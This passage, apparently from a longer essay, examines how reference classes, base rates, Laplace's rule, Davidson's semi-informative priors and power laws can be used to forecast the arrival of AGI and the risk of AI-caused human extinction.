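In a wider comparison of methods for forecasting conflicts, Green found that structured analogies were more accurate than unaided opinion but less accurate than role-playing. Analogies were right 45% of the time and role-playing 62%. In role-playing, people take the parts of the two sides, and their decision becomes the forecast. This is much closer to an inside view, because the players work through the interests and options of the people in that particular dispute.

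### What carries over to AI

These methods work almost unchanged for some ordinary questions about AI. A data centre is a large building project, so a forecaster can estimate when a new one will open by adding the usual delay of similar projects to the builder's schedule. The methods are harder to apply to questions about the arrival of transformative AI or the loss of human control, because there are no completed cases.

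The outcomes in most of the tests described here were also known quickly. The students finished their tutorial within two weeks, the language models' questions closed within a month, and most tournament questions close within about a year. Railways take much longer, but Flyvbjerg could still measure the errors because many railways had already opened, so a distant outcome is not in itself an obstacle to testing.

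A correction for bias is especially hard to justify without finished cases. The students and the railway planners erred in a known direction, and the benefit of an uplift depends on knowing that direction. Until transformative AI arrives, a forecast of its date can be shown to be wrong only if it was too early. A forecast of 2060 might be 30 years too late, but nobody can count it as an error until the event happens. Someone who adds ten years to a forecast because past enthusiasts were disappointed is therefore relying on a record that cannot yet include any forecasts that were too late.

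Structured analogies need fewer cases, so they look better suited to AI. Forecasters could list several comparisons and rate them before deciding what they imply, which would make it harder to play reference class tennis with only the favourable ones. But the method did best when experts had lived through the case they were comparing, and no one today lived through the invention of farming or the spread of steam power. With second-hand analogies, its accuracy was 37%, only slightly above the 32% of unaided experts, even though those analogies came from disputes much like the ones the experts were forecasting.

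The tests also provide little evidence on the choice that divides Hanson and Yudkowsky. Most of them compared a fairly close reference class with intuition, but for AI the choice is often between a distant reference class and a detailed causal argument that nobody has been able to check. Project data support Hanson's view, since forecasts based on past projects were more accurate than both simulation and extrapolation from work in progress. There is support for Yudkowsky's view in the role-playing results and in the tutorial experiment, where the students' plans were wrong but forecasts based on their own record would have been even less accurate.

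## How to choose between reference classes and combine several

In most of these tests the forecasters had an obvious reference class, such as other railways. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the logician John Venn described a case in which two classes look equally good. He supposed that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so the two classes lead to opposite conclusions about whether he should move there.

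The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This rule works well when one class lies inside another. Someone insuring a brick house should prefer fire statistics for brick houses to those for all houses, as long as the data cover enough brick houses. But the classes of Englishmen and tuberculosis patients overlap without either lying inside the other. The class that fits Smith best is Englishmen with tuberculosis, and his doctor has no statistics on them.

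The doctor can't work out how Madeira affects Englishmen with tuberculosis from the separate figures for Englishmen and tuberculosis patients. Suppose 1,000 Englishmen and 100 tuberculosis patients live in Madeira, and ten people belong to both groups. Madeira could have harmed exactly nine out of ten Englishmen and helped exactly nine out of ten patients, whether it helped all ten people in both groups or harmed them all.

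A class can also be too narrow. If the brick house has a blue front door, the insurer could look only at brick houses with blue front doors. The door's colour has nothing to do with fires, so this only leaves fewer cases to learn from. Even with just ten yes-or-no features, the house belongs to 1,024 possible classes, because the insurer can require other houses to match it on any combination of the ten. The insurer can't use Reichenbach's rule to work out which features matter, or how many cases make a statistic reliable.

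Philosophers of law have a similar puzzle, which L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977. In a 2020 version by Renée Bolinger, 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only 10 paid. The crowd included ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if his reference class is the whole crowd, 10% if it is the Scouts and 33% if it is the Canadians.

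These numbers unintentionally determine whether Alfred paid. If he had not, the other nine Scouts and the other two Canadians must all have paid. That would be 11 people, but only 10 paid, so Alfred must have paid. The puzzle would work as intended if 11 people had paid. You can't deduce that Alfred paid from any one of the three percentages, because the deduction depends on how the classes overlap, and a forecaster who picks a single class never considers the overlap.

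Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects every theory of probability that gives any guidance about which probabilities to use, not just those that define probability as a frequency. Some philosophers, for example, define probability as a physical tendency. But a tendency depends on the circumstances, so they still have to decide whether Smith's circumstances include his nationality, his illness or both.

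Other philosophers define probability as a degree of belief. If they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, they avoid the problem, but then Smith's doctor may choose almost any probability. If they also require her beliefs to match known frequencies, she has to decide which frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that anyone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief must still decide which facts should constrain those beliefs.

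Hájek separates a metaphysical version of the problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical version is about whether Smith has one true probability of recovering in Madeira. Hájek thinks he does not, because a probability is always relative to some condition. Smith can have one probability as an Englishman and another as a patient without contradiction. The epistemological version is about which probability his doctor should act on, since she still has to decide whether to send him. Governments deciding what to do about AI are in the same position.

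### Many predictions and a single case

A hospital makes thousands of predictions, so it can use the outcomes to settle disagreements about reference classes. Suppose it has two models that predict whether a patient will return within 12 weeks. For one group of 1,000 patients, the first predicts that 40% will return and the second predicts 20%. Whatever percentage returns, at least one model will be wrong by at least ten percentage points. The hospital can correct whichever model did badly on this group, then look for another group on which the two disagree.

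Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein proved in 2023 that this process ends fairly quickly, because each correction lowers a model's average squared error by at least a minimum amount and the error cannot fall below zero. For two models with an average squared error of at most 0.1, the hospital would need about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases, ignoring constant factors, to make them agree to within five percentage points on 95% of patients. Every group on which the models disagree becomes a new class to check, so the hospital does not have to choose the right classes beforehand.

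The method cannot settle a disagreement about one patient, because forecasts of 20% and 40% are both compatible with her returning and with her not returning. The arrival of advanced AI is also a single case. If one forecaster gives it a 20% chance by 2035 and another gives it 40%, its arrival by that date would favour the higher forecast only by a factor of two.

The two forecasters could instead compare their records on smaller questions, such as next year's test scores, but they would again have to argue that skill at those questions carries over to the larger one. The theorem does not support that argument, because it assumes that all the cases come from the same source.

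### Letting past cases choose the class

Courts need a way to choose a reference class because each side would otherwise present the one that suits it. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, mentions statistics on the rarity of a DNA profile, the value of damaged property and the chance that a defendant will reoffend. In one American case, a court had to estimate how much heroin a man had smuggled on earlier trips through a New York airport. The estimate used the amounts carried by other Nigerian smugglers whom customs officers had caught there. The man was also a toll collector, so someone had to decide to classify him by nationality rather than by job.

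Cheng's full essay, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), proposes a solution from model selection, the branch of statistics for choosing between models of the same data. The Akaike information criterion, a common tool, scores each model as 2*j* − 2 ln *L*, where *j* is the number of rates the model estimates and *L* is the probability it gives to the recorded outcomes. A lower score is better. Splitting a class in two never worsens the fit to past cases and usually improves it, but the extra rate adds 2 to the score. The split is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers −2 ln *L* by more than 2.

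The chemical company planning a plant with a new process might have records of 100 plants, of which 50 opened late and 10 used a new process. If 7 of those 10 were late, a single class scores 140.6 and a split into new and old processes scores 140.8. Lower is better, so the company should keep the single class and forecast a 50% chance of delay. If 8 of the 10 were late, the split scores 138.4, so the company should use the class of new-process plants and forecast 80%, which is 30 percentage points higher because of one more late plant among the 10.

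The criterion penalises classes that are too detailed, but someone can still study the records first and then invent a class to suit them, and anyone who tries enough classes will find one that fits by luck. Transformative AI poses a more basic problem, because forecasters have no past arrivals of it with which to test whether it behaves like other technologies. Similarly, if the company had no records of plants with new processes, it could not use the criterion to find out whether a new process matters.

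Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, responds to Cheng with a puzzle that AI researchers call the Nixon Diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Feature selection is a set of methods for finding which properties of a case help to predict its outcome. An insurer could use it to rule out an irrelevant property, such as a blue front door. It helps less with Nixon because his religion and his party are both relevant to whether he was a pacifist, and a forecaster would still want data on Republican Quakers.

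### Using a small class and a large one together

The company could avoid the sudden jump from 50% to 80% by using both classes. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves the rate in a small class towards the rate in a larger one. If the small class has *n* cases and a rate of *s*, and the larger class has a rate of *m*, the forecast is

(*ns* + *km*) / (*n* + *k*)

where *k* is the number of cases that the larger class's rate counts for. With *k* set at 10, the company would forecast 60% if 7 of the 10 new-process plants were late and 65% if 8 were. One more late plant now makes a difference of only five points.

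The company can estimate *k* from how much small classes of plants usually differ. If their true rates of delay are typically about 15 percentage points from the average, *k* should be about 10. If the rates are closer to the average, *k* should be larger, because an unusual rate among ten plants is then more likely to be due to chance.

Kahneman and Tversky's correction, *m* + *r*(*g* − *m*), works the same way. The intuitive guess *g* replaces the small class's rate, and *r* replaces *n*/(*n* + *k*). Both fractions have to be estimated from experience. Suppose someone's reference class gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe (*m*) and her own reasoning gives 50% (*g*). The corrected forecast is 11% if *r* is 0.2 and 30% if *r* is 0.6. Nobody can calculate *r* here, because there is no record of such guesses and their outcomes.

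Shrinkage doesn't help with an empty class. Transformative AI has never arrived, so *n* is zero and the formula gives the rate in the larger class. The forecaster still has to decide whether that larger class is technologies, growth revolutions or new species.

### Weights and averages

In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser recommends using several reference classes and weighting them by how relevant they seem. He quotes a complaint about Hanson's growth modes that nobody should be able to predict that the economy will take between a month and a year to double in the next mode. A forecast that precise is overconfident when it comes from a single reference class.

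*Combining Forecasts* describes a simple way to weight reference classes, using the example of whether a book called *Will* would stay in the top three of a weekly ranking. The largest class was books that had been in the top three the week before, but it was also the least similar to *Will*. A closer match on the previous two weeks' positions left only two books, one of which stayed in the top three. The forecaster gives each class a score out of 10 based on its size and its similarity to *Will*, and the largest class gets 6. She then averages the classes' rates, weighted by these scores.

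This is quick and probably better than picking one class, but a single score combines how relevant a class is with how precisely its rate is known. More cases make the rate more precise but don't make the class more relevant. AI forecasters know much more about how often ordinary products fail than about what happens when a more capable species appears, but that is a poor reason to prefer products as a comparison.

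A more formal method, Bayesian model averaging, weights each model by the probability that it is the correct one. In theory it should be the best way to combine models, but Monteith and colleagues found in 2011 that it tends to do worse in tests than cruder methods. They explained that it assumes exactly one model is correct, so as data accumulate it puts nearly all the weight on one model, even when a mixture would fit better. When they changed it to search for the best mixture, it did better than the cruder methods. Someone who thinks AI resembles electricity in some respects and farming in others might therefore want a mixture too, but the researchers could work out the proportions from known outcomes, which an AI forecaster doesn't have.

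The forecaster must also choose a type of average. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%. To take a geometric mean, forecasters usually convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the odds together, take the *n*th root for *n* probabilities, and convert the result back to a probability. For 10% and 0.1% this gives about 1%. Large probabilities dominate the arithmetic mean, whereas dividing one of the probabilities by ten lowers the geometric mean by about the same factor as multiplying it by ten would raise it.

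The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the classes is right and the forecaster doesn't know which. If two classes give 10% and 0.1%, and each is equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is half of 10% plus half of 0.1%, or about 5%. The geometric mean is more popular for combining several people's forecasts, partly because it stops one person's very high number from dominating. But a single forecast of zero makes the whole average zero.

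### Freitas-Groff's collection

Freitas-Groff calculated both kinds of average for his reference classes. The table gives his figures for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | What he estimates | Lowest and highest estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 0 and 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
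| Known threats to humanity | Chance of extinction from asteroids, biological attacks and similar threats | 0 and 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes extinction | 0.61% and 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| AI incidents so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 and 0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 and 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |
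| Weighted average of the classes | | | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The estimate from the species class depends on what is counted. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest animals, died out shortly after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff also counts the other great apes as intelligent species, and as far as he knows none of them has wiped out another species. He therefore divides the 50% by the eight great ape species, which gives 6.25%. He also tries dividing it by the roughly 450 primate species, which gives 0.11%. Other estimates come from mammals that people introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eaters made no difference.

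He then has to decide how much of this would happen within fifty years. If superhuman AI acts no faster than a biological species, the estimates based on humans fall to roughly zero. If its pace depends on how much computation it does, he expects fifty years to be long enough for the full effect.

With equal weights, the three megafauna figures alone have an arithmetic mean of 19% and a geometric mean of 4%. With his weights, the whole class has an arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a geometric mean of 0.524%, so the choice of average changes the answer by a factor of nearly 13 on the same evidence about animals. Later in the same document he gives these last two figures as 8.24% and 0.907%, so they are not exact.

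I think the arithmetic mean is easier to defend for this class. The figures of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% all come from the same extinctions, divided by different numbers because Freitas-Groff is unsure which animals to count, so they are not three independent opinions about a risk. If one of those counts is right and he cannot tell which, an arithmetic mean represents his uncertainty correctly.

Whether the other apes belong in the class is harder to settle. Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff cites, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. This supports counting apes, since it shows that greater intelligence does not always bring power over other species. But the worry is about AI that surpasses people, and someone could reasonably keep the 50% on the grounds that only humans show what a species with such abilities does.

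Even then, using the figure means treating humanity as a typical large animal. Other human species might be a closer match. Of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of modern humans, while changes in climate seem to have killed off most of the others. One in 18 is about 6%, but the evidence about those extinctions is so unclear that this rate adds little.

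The remaining classes have less in common with the event he wants to forecast. The product class includes recalled cars, recalled meat and withdrawn drugs, none of which threatened humanity's survival. For AI incidents, he has to extrapolate from the harm in recorded incidents to 8 billion deaths, and he calls the fit tenuous and poor. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so his figure for threatening inventions depends heavily on the prior he chose.

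Freitas-Groff starts with equal weights, reduces them for estimates that largely repeat each other, and adjusts them where he finds the case for a class especially strong. The species class gets the most weight, followed by known threats, and the others get far less. The species class cannot have more than 56% of the total weight, because at 56% it alone would account for the whole arithmetic average of 3.75%.

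The effect of these weights depends on the type of average. Suppose a forecaster uses only the species class and the known threats. With arithmetic means, raising the weight on species from 25% to 75% raises the probability of extinction from 1.7% to 5.0%. With geometric means, the same change raises it 38-fold, from about 0.002% to 0.085%. A forecaster who uses geometric means therefore has to choose the weights much more carefully, although nobody has a precise way to set them.

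Very small estimates can also distort the geometric mean. Freitas-Groff's list of known threats includes a collapse of the vacuum of space, to which he assigns a yearly probability of 1 in 10<sup>660</sup>. If it had the same weight as the other 15 entries, it would pull the geometric mean below 1 in 10<sup>41</sup>, but he reports a mean of about 1 in 14 million. This is because he replaces any zero with the next smallest estimate, and he evidently treats the vacuum figure as a zero. The replacement is sensible, but it makes the geometric mean depend partly on which other tiny estimate happens to be on the list.

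The table also contains at least one mistake. For AI incidents, the geometric mean of 0.139% is higher than the highest estimate, which is impossible for an average. In Freitas-Groff's forecast of the share of the economy that AI will take over, the average of 30.5% is lower than the lowest estimate, 34.3%. Both errors would occur if the weights within those classes did not add up to one. Correcting the incidents class would probably not change the overall result much, because it has so little weight. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and non-academic.

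The two overall averages, 3.75% and 0.032%, differ by a factor of more than 100, but both fall inside his final range for extinction, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimate of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control is much higher, at 5% to 60%. He bases that estimate partly on a comparison of AI with governments and companies, which he treats as more intelligent than any individual. People might still direct the AI systems that controlled those resources, so the figure is not a probability that humans lose control.

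### Whether to fix the classes in advance

With so many defensible choices, a forecaster can easily pick the classes and the average that give the answer she already believed. Medical researchers deal with a similar temptation by registering a trial's plan before they see its results. Forecasters could likewise commit to a list of classes, a set of weights and a type of average before they calculate anything. Someone who had chosen the arithmetic mean could not switch to the geometric mean because 6.69% looked too high.

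A forecaster who answers many questions could test a rule for choosing reference classes by applying it to a hundred of them and comparing its accuracy with that of other rules. The support for Green and Armstrong's rule of following the most similar analogy comes from this kind of test. But a rule for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive could be tested only once.

Fixing the list of reference classes in advance would not end reference class tennis about AI, because people know roughly what each class implies before they do any arithmetic. They expect a low probability from comparing AI with failed prophecies and a high one from comparing it with the arrival of humans among the megafauna, so they would argue over which classes to put on the list.

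Reference classes might be better if the people choosing them did not know what the forecast was about. Green and Armstrong disguised most of their conflicts so that the experts would not recognise them. Disguising AI would be much harder, because a description that mentioned its intelligence would reveal the subject, and leaving the intelligence out would omit the feature people disagree about most.

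A more practical approach would be for the different sides to agree on one list that includes everyone's preferred classes, then publish the results under several sets of weights and both types of average. Freitas-Groff has done part of this by inviting readers to copy his spreadsheet and change the weights. Two readers might still get estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, but they could find out whether they disagree about the danger of AI or about whether to include chimpanzees in the comparison.

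## What base rates can say about an event that has never happened

Nobody has built AGI and humanity has not died out, so both events have a past frequency of zero, but their probability can still be above zero. AI research began as a field in 1956, roughly 70 years ago, and an event with a 1% chance each year has about a 50% chance of not happening in 70 years. A forecaster therefore needs a way to estimate a probability above zero from a record in which the event has never happened.

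### Three rules for a record of zero

Suppose each year of AI research is a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). For *n* + 1 failures, the average is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next trial also fails, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore 1/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession for a record with no successes.

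After *n* trials without a success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 70 years without AGI, this rule gives it a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in the next year and a 12% chance of arriving in the next ten.

Using Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the record. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on values of *p* close to 0 and 1, which suits events that nearly always or nearly never happen. Using Jeffreys's prior is equivalent to adding only half a success and half a failure, so real failures outweigh it sooner. For AGI in the next ten years, it gives about 6%, half of Laplace's figure.

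The "rule of three" uses no prior. It gives the highest *p* at which a record of *n* failures would still have at least a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which for 70 years is 4.3% a year, or about 35% over ten years. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, since a *p* of zero fits the record perfectly.

All three rules assume that the chance of success stays the same from one trial to the next. Laplace's and Jeffreys's also start with a 50% chance that the first trial succeeds. Someone using Laplace's rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years if they counted each year as a trial, and 99% if they counted each month. The unit matters much less after a long record, and today months and years both give about 12% for the next decade. That estimate is probably still too high, since the rule's early estimates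 were absurdly high.

### Replacing Laplace's 50%

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50% with a figure based on reference classes. This figure, the first-trial probability, is the chance that the first year of serious work produces AGI. Davidson's definition of AGI also requires the software to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

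A first-trial probability of *f* is like starting with one imaginary success and 1/*f* − 1 imaginary failures. After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next *m* trials is

*m* / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

This is Laplace's rule when *f* is 1/2. If *f* is 1/300 instead, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose *f*:

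| Reference class | Evidence | What it implies for *f* | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Changes that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | About ten, of which he expects fewer than 0.5 to succeed per decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
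| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year | About 1/170 | Least |

He has the best data on mathematical conjectures, but he thinks they are the class least like AGI. The class he trusts most includes only fields that reached their goals. He tried to allow for this in the 1/300 estimate, which implies a 25% chance of success in the first century of work. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon. Of these three, people have achieved only flying to the Moon.

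Davidson put *f* between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says someone could reasonably choose numbers that differ from his by a factor of three or more.

Davidson also had to decide how quickly failures should change the forecast. A coin known to be fair and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss, but ten tails in a row should change your forecast much more for the second. Davidson sets how quickly the forecast changes through the number of imaginary successes. If the reference classes disagree about how hard AGI is, a forecaster should start with fewer imaginary successes, so that real failures count for more. He prefers a number between 0.5 and 1. With *f* at 1/300, this choice changes his forecast by less than one percentage point.

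### When to start counting, and what to count

The usual starting date is 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Davidson also considers 2000, roughly when, by one estimate, a billion dollars could first buy about as much computing power as a human brain has. Someone could also start from about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. The table applies Davidson's formula to the ten years from 2026.

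| First-trial probability | Counting from 1650 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2.6% | 12% | 27% |
| 1/100 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The starting date strongly affects the forecast under Laplace's rule but has little effect when *f* is small, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial would cut the forecast to about 0.1% whatever *f* is, but ancient years should count for less because technology advanced so slowly then. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials.

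Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. Research in the United States typically grew by about 4.3% a year, while the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11%, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half years at the typical growth rate. This gives more weight to both future years and past failures. With *f* at 1/300, the forecast for the next ten years rises from 2.6% to about 5%.

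His third unit is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To compare this with research, he used an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. The computing power needed had halved about five and a half times while total research roughly doubled, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power.

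The result depends on how much developers will spend. Davidson's forecast for 2036 was 7% if the largest training run by then cost $100 million and 13% if it cost $100 billion. The lower spending figure was out of date by 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Davidson also tried estimates based on the computation in a human childhood and in the whole of animal evolution, which raised his average for this unit to 15%.

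He then started with a 30% weight on each of the three units and 10% on AGI being impossible, and adjusted these weights according to how well each assumption had predicted the absence of AGI by 2020. This gave about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and 20% by 2100. With other inputs he found plausible, the figure for 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%.

### What past failure shows

Davidson's model gives little support to the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long without success. If the chance of success in the first year of trying was 1/300, 70 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only to 1/370. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance in the next decade must have thought it extremely hard before anyone tried, or be relying on evidence about AI itself.

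The record of failure is better evidence against great optimism. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. By 2020, she would have been about 94% sure that it was impossible, because the rule made success by then very likely if AGI was possible. With *f* at 1/300, her 20% would have risen only to 23%.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a post explaining Davidson's model, calls the model useless. He argues that no attempt at AGI is a clear-cut "first trial", so there is no sensible value for the probability that the first trial succeeds. Davidson accepts that research is not really a series of independent trials, but he argues that the model gives a reasonable spread of probability over how long AGI might take. He adds that other ways of spreading the probability would change his forecast by less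 than a factor of two.

He tested this with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so that success in the first few years is very unlikely. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%. When he counted in calendar years, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

These models assume no knowledge of how many achievements remain. If a forecaster in 2020 had known that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years of effort, even Laplace's generous prior would have given less than a 1% chance of AGI by 2036, instead of 20%. One fact about the state of the research can change the forecast more than the choice between Laplace's prior and Davidson's.

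### How much the evidence of 2026 changes

Davidson designed his prior for someone who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year, this person hears how much research and computing power has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI, but never what AI systems can do. Davidson says such a prior is of little use when better evidence is available, just as nobody needs one to forecast an iPhone release after Apple has announced the date.

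The isolated forecaster becomes more pessimistic as years pass without AGI. When Davidson assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central forecast for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. The forecast fell partly because fewer years remained, but also because the model counts the five years to 2025 as failures, even though AI systems improved enormously during them.

A forecaster who raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.6% to 50% must think the evidence is about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. Test scores alone are probably not strong enough evidence for that. Narayanan and Kapoor expected rapid gains on tests such as ARC-AGI-3 but slow progress towards replacing human workers. Anthropic's self-reported figure of 26% for research and development that AI systems do with little supervision is more relevant.

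The evidence is much stronger against very late dates. With *f* at 1/300 and calendar years as trials, the prior does not make AGI more likely than not until about 2395. If AGI were still centuries away, we would not expect AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research already. A forecaster in 2026 should therefore move much of the prior's probability from later centuries to this one. How much of it belongs before 2036 depends on what today's systems still cannot do and how fast that is changing, and the prior contains no information about either.

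### Human extinction and the problem of survivorship

Forecasters can apply the same rules to human extinction, for which the record is much longer. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall did this in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), based on the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had more than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping people out each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be 10%. They therefore concluded that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century. Counting the roughly two million years of the genus *Homo* lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

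Humanity's survival so far is hard to use as a base rate because, if humans had died out, no one would be left to record the extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper. "Anthropic" refers to the conditions that observers need in order to exist.

Suppose that 1,000 planets each have a species like ours, and that a catastrophe strikes half of the planets and kills nine out of ten of the species on them. This leaves 500 species that escaped the catastrophe and 50 that lived through it. Only 9% of the surviving species would find the catastrophe in their past, although it struck half of the planets. If it had killed every species it struck, no surviving species would find it in its past, however common it was.

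The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this does not bias estimates of risk. The dispute is largely about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. If one theory gives a fatal catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, people have a 99% chance of still being here under the first and a 50% chance under the second, so their survival favours the first by about two to one. But someone who takes her existence for granted would expect to find no such catastrophe in the past under either theory, so she learns nothing from its absence.

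John Leslie's firing squad example supports counting survival as evidence. A prisoner faces 50 marksmen, and all of them miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Critics can reply that the prisoner existed before the shooting and could wonder whether he would survive, whereas none of us existed beforehand to wonder whether humanity would last long enough to produce us.

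Reasoning about observers can also lead to earlier forecasts of AGI. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* argues that if the number of people qualified to ask about AGI grows exponentially until it arrives, the median such person lives one doubling time before AGI arrives. At 11% growth a year, that is less than seven years. The argument requires people to treat themselves as random members of this group. Researchers who applied it in 1990 would have expected AGI before 2000.

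Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall judged that survivorship bias was unlikely to change their limits. Even someone who takes her own existence for granted can learn from the age of her species. If extinction were likely in any given millennium, most people would live early in their species' history, and few would live 200,000 years into it. This argument is weaker if only people with modern science can ask the question, because a species may need to survive for a very long time before it develops science.

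Evidence that does not depend on human survival is more convincing. Mammal species typically last around a million years, and the extinction of another species does not prevent people from studying it. The Moon's craters record impacts in this part of the solar system, whether or not anyone on Earth lived through them. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation to estimate the maximum rate of catastrophes that destroy whole planets. If these were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe had time to strike. Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such catastrophes happen at most about once every billion years.

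None of this evidence limits the risk from dangers that people created recently. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, and by the rule of three, surviving that long rules out only a yearly extinction risk above roughly 4%. Forecasters can learn more from disasters that left survivors, because survivorship bias distorts the record of those disasters much less. There is no record yet for AI systems capable of overpowering humanity, so *n* is zero and Davidson's formula for the first year returns the *f* that the forecaster chose. Freitas-Groff faced much the same problem in choosing a prior for inventions that might cause extinction.

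## What the sizes of past wars, pandemics and disasters imply

No disaster has killed everyone, but wars and pandemics have killed from a few thousand to tens of millions of people. If their death tolls follow a regular pattern, a forecaster can extend it beyond the largest toll on record to estimate the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone.

The pattern researchers use most often is a power law. If an event kills at least *m* people, the chance that it kills at least *x* is

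(*m*/*x*)<sup>*α*</sup>

where *α* is the tail exponent. Suppose something kills at least a million people. Eight billion, roughly everyone alive, is 8,000 times as many. With an exponent of 1, the chance that the event kills eight billion is 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. With an exponent of 0.5, it is 1 in the square root of 8,000, or about 1.1%. Halving the exponent makes the forecast about 90 times higher.

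When the exponent is 1 or less, the average of past death tolls is a very poor guide to future ones. With an exponent of 0.5, events at least 100 times as large are a tenth as common, so each such step up in size adds more deaths than the one before. The average then depends mostly on whether the record includes an extremely large event, and it never settles on a value, however long the record grows. Statisticians call distributions with such large extremes heavy-tailed.

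*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates power laws with people's heights. If Americans' heights followed a power law but still averaged 1.7 metres, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would find many tiny people in a row, then a giant who drastically changed the average.

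### Wars and the long peace

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied wars between 1820 and 1945 and claimed that their sizes follow a power law and that they start at random at a constant average rate. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* points out that the power law implies no statistical break between ordinary wars and catastrophic ones. A forecaster might therefore learn about the rare catastrophic wars from the common smaller ones.

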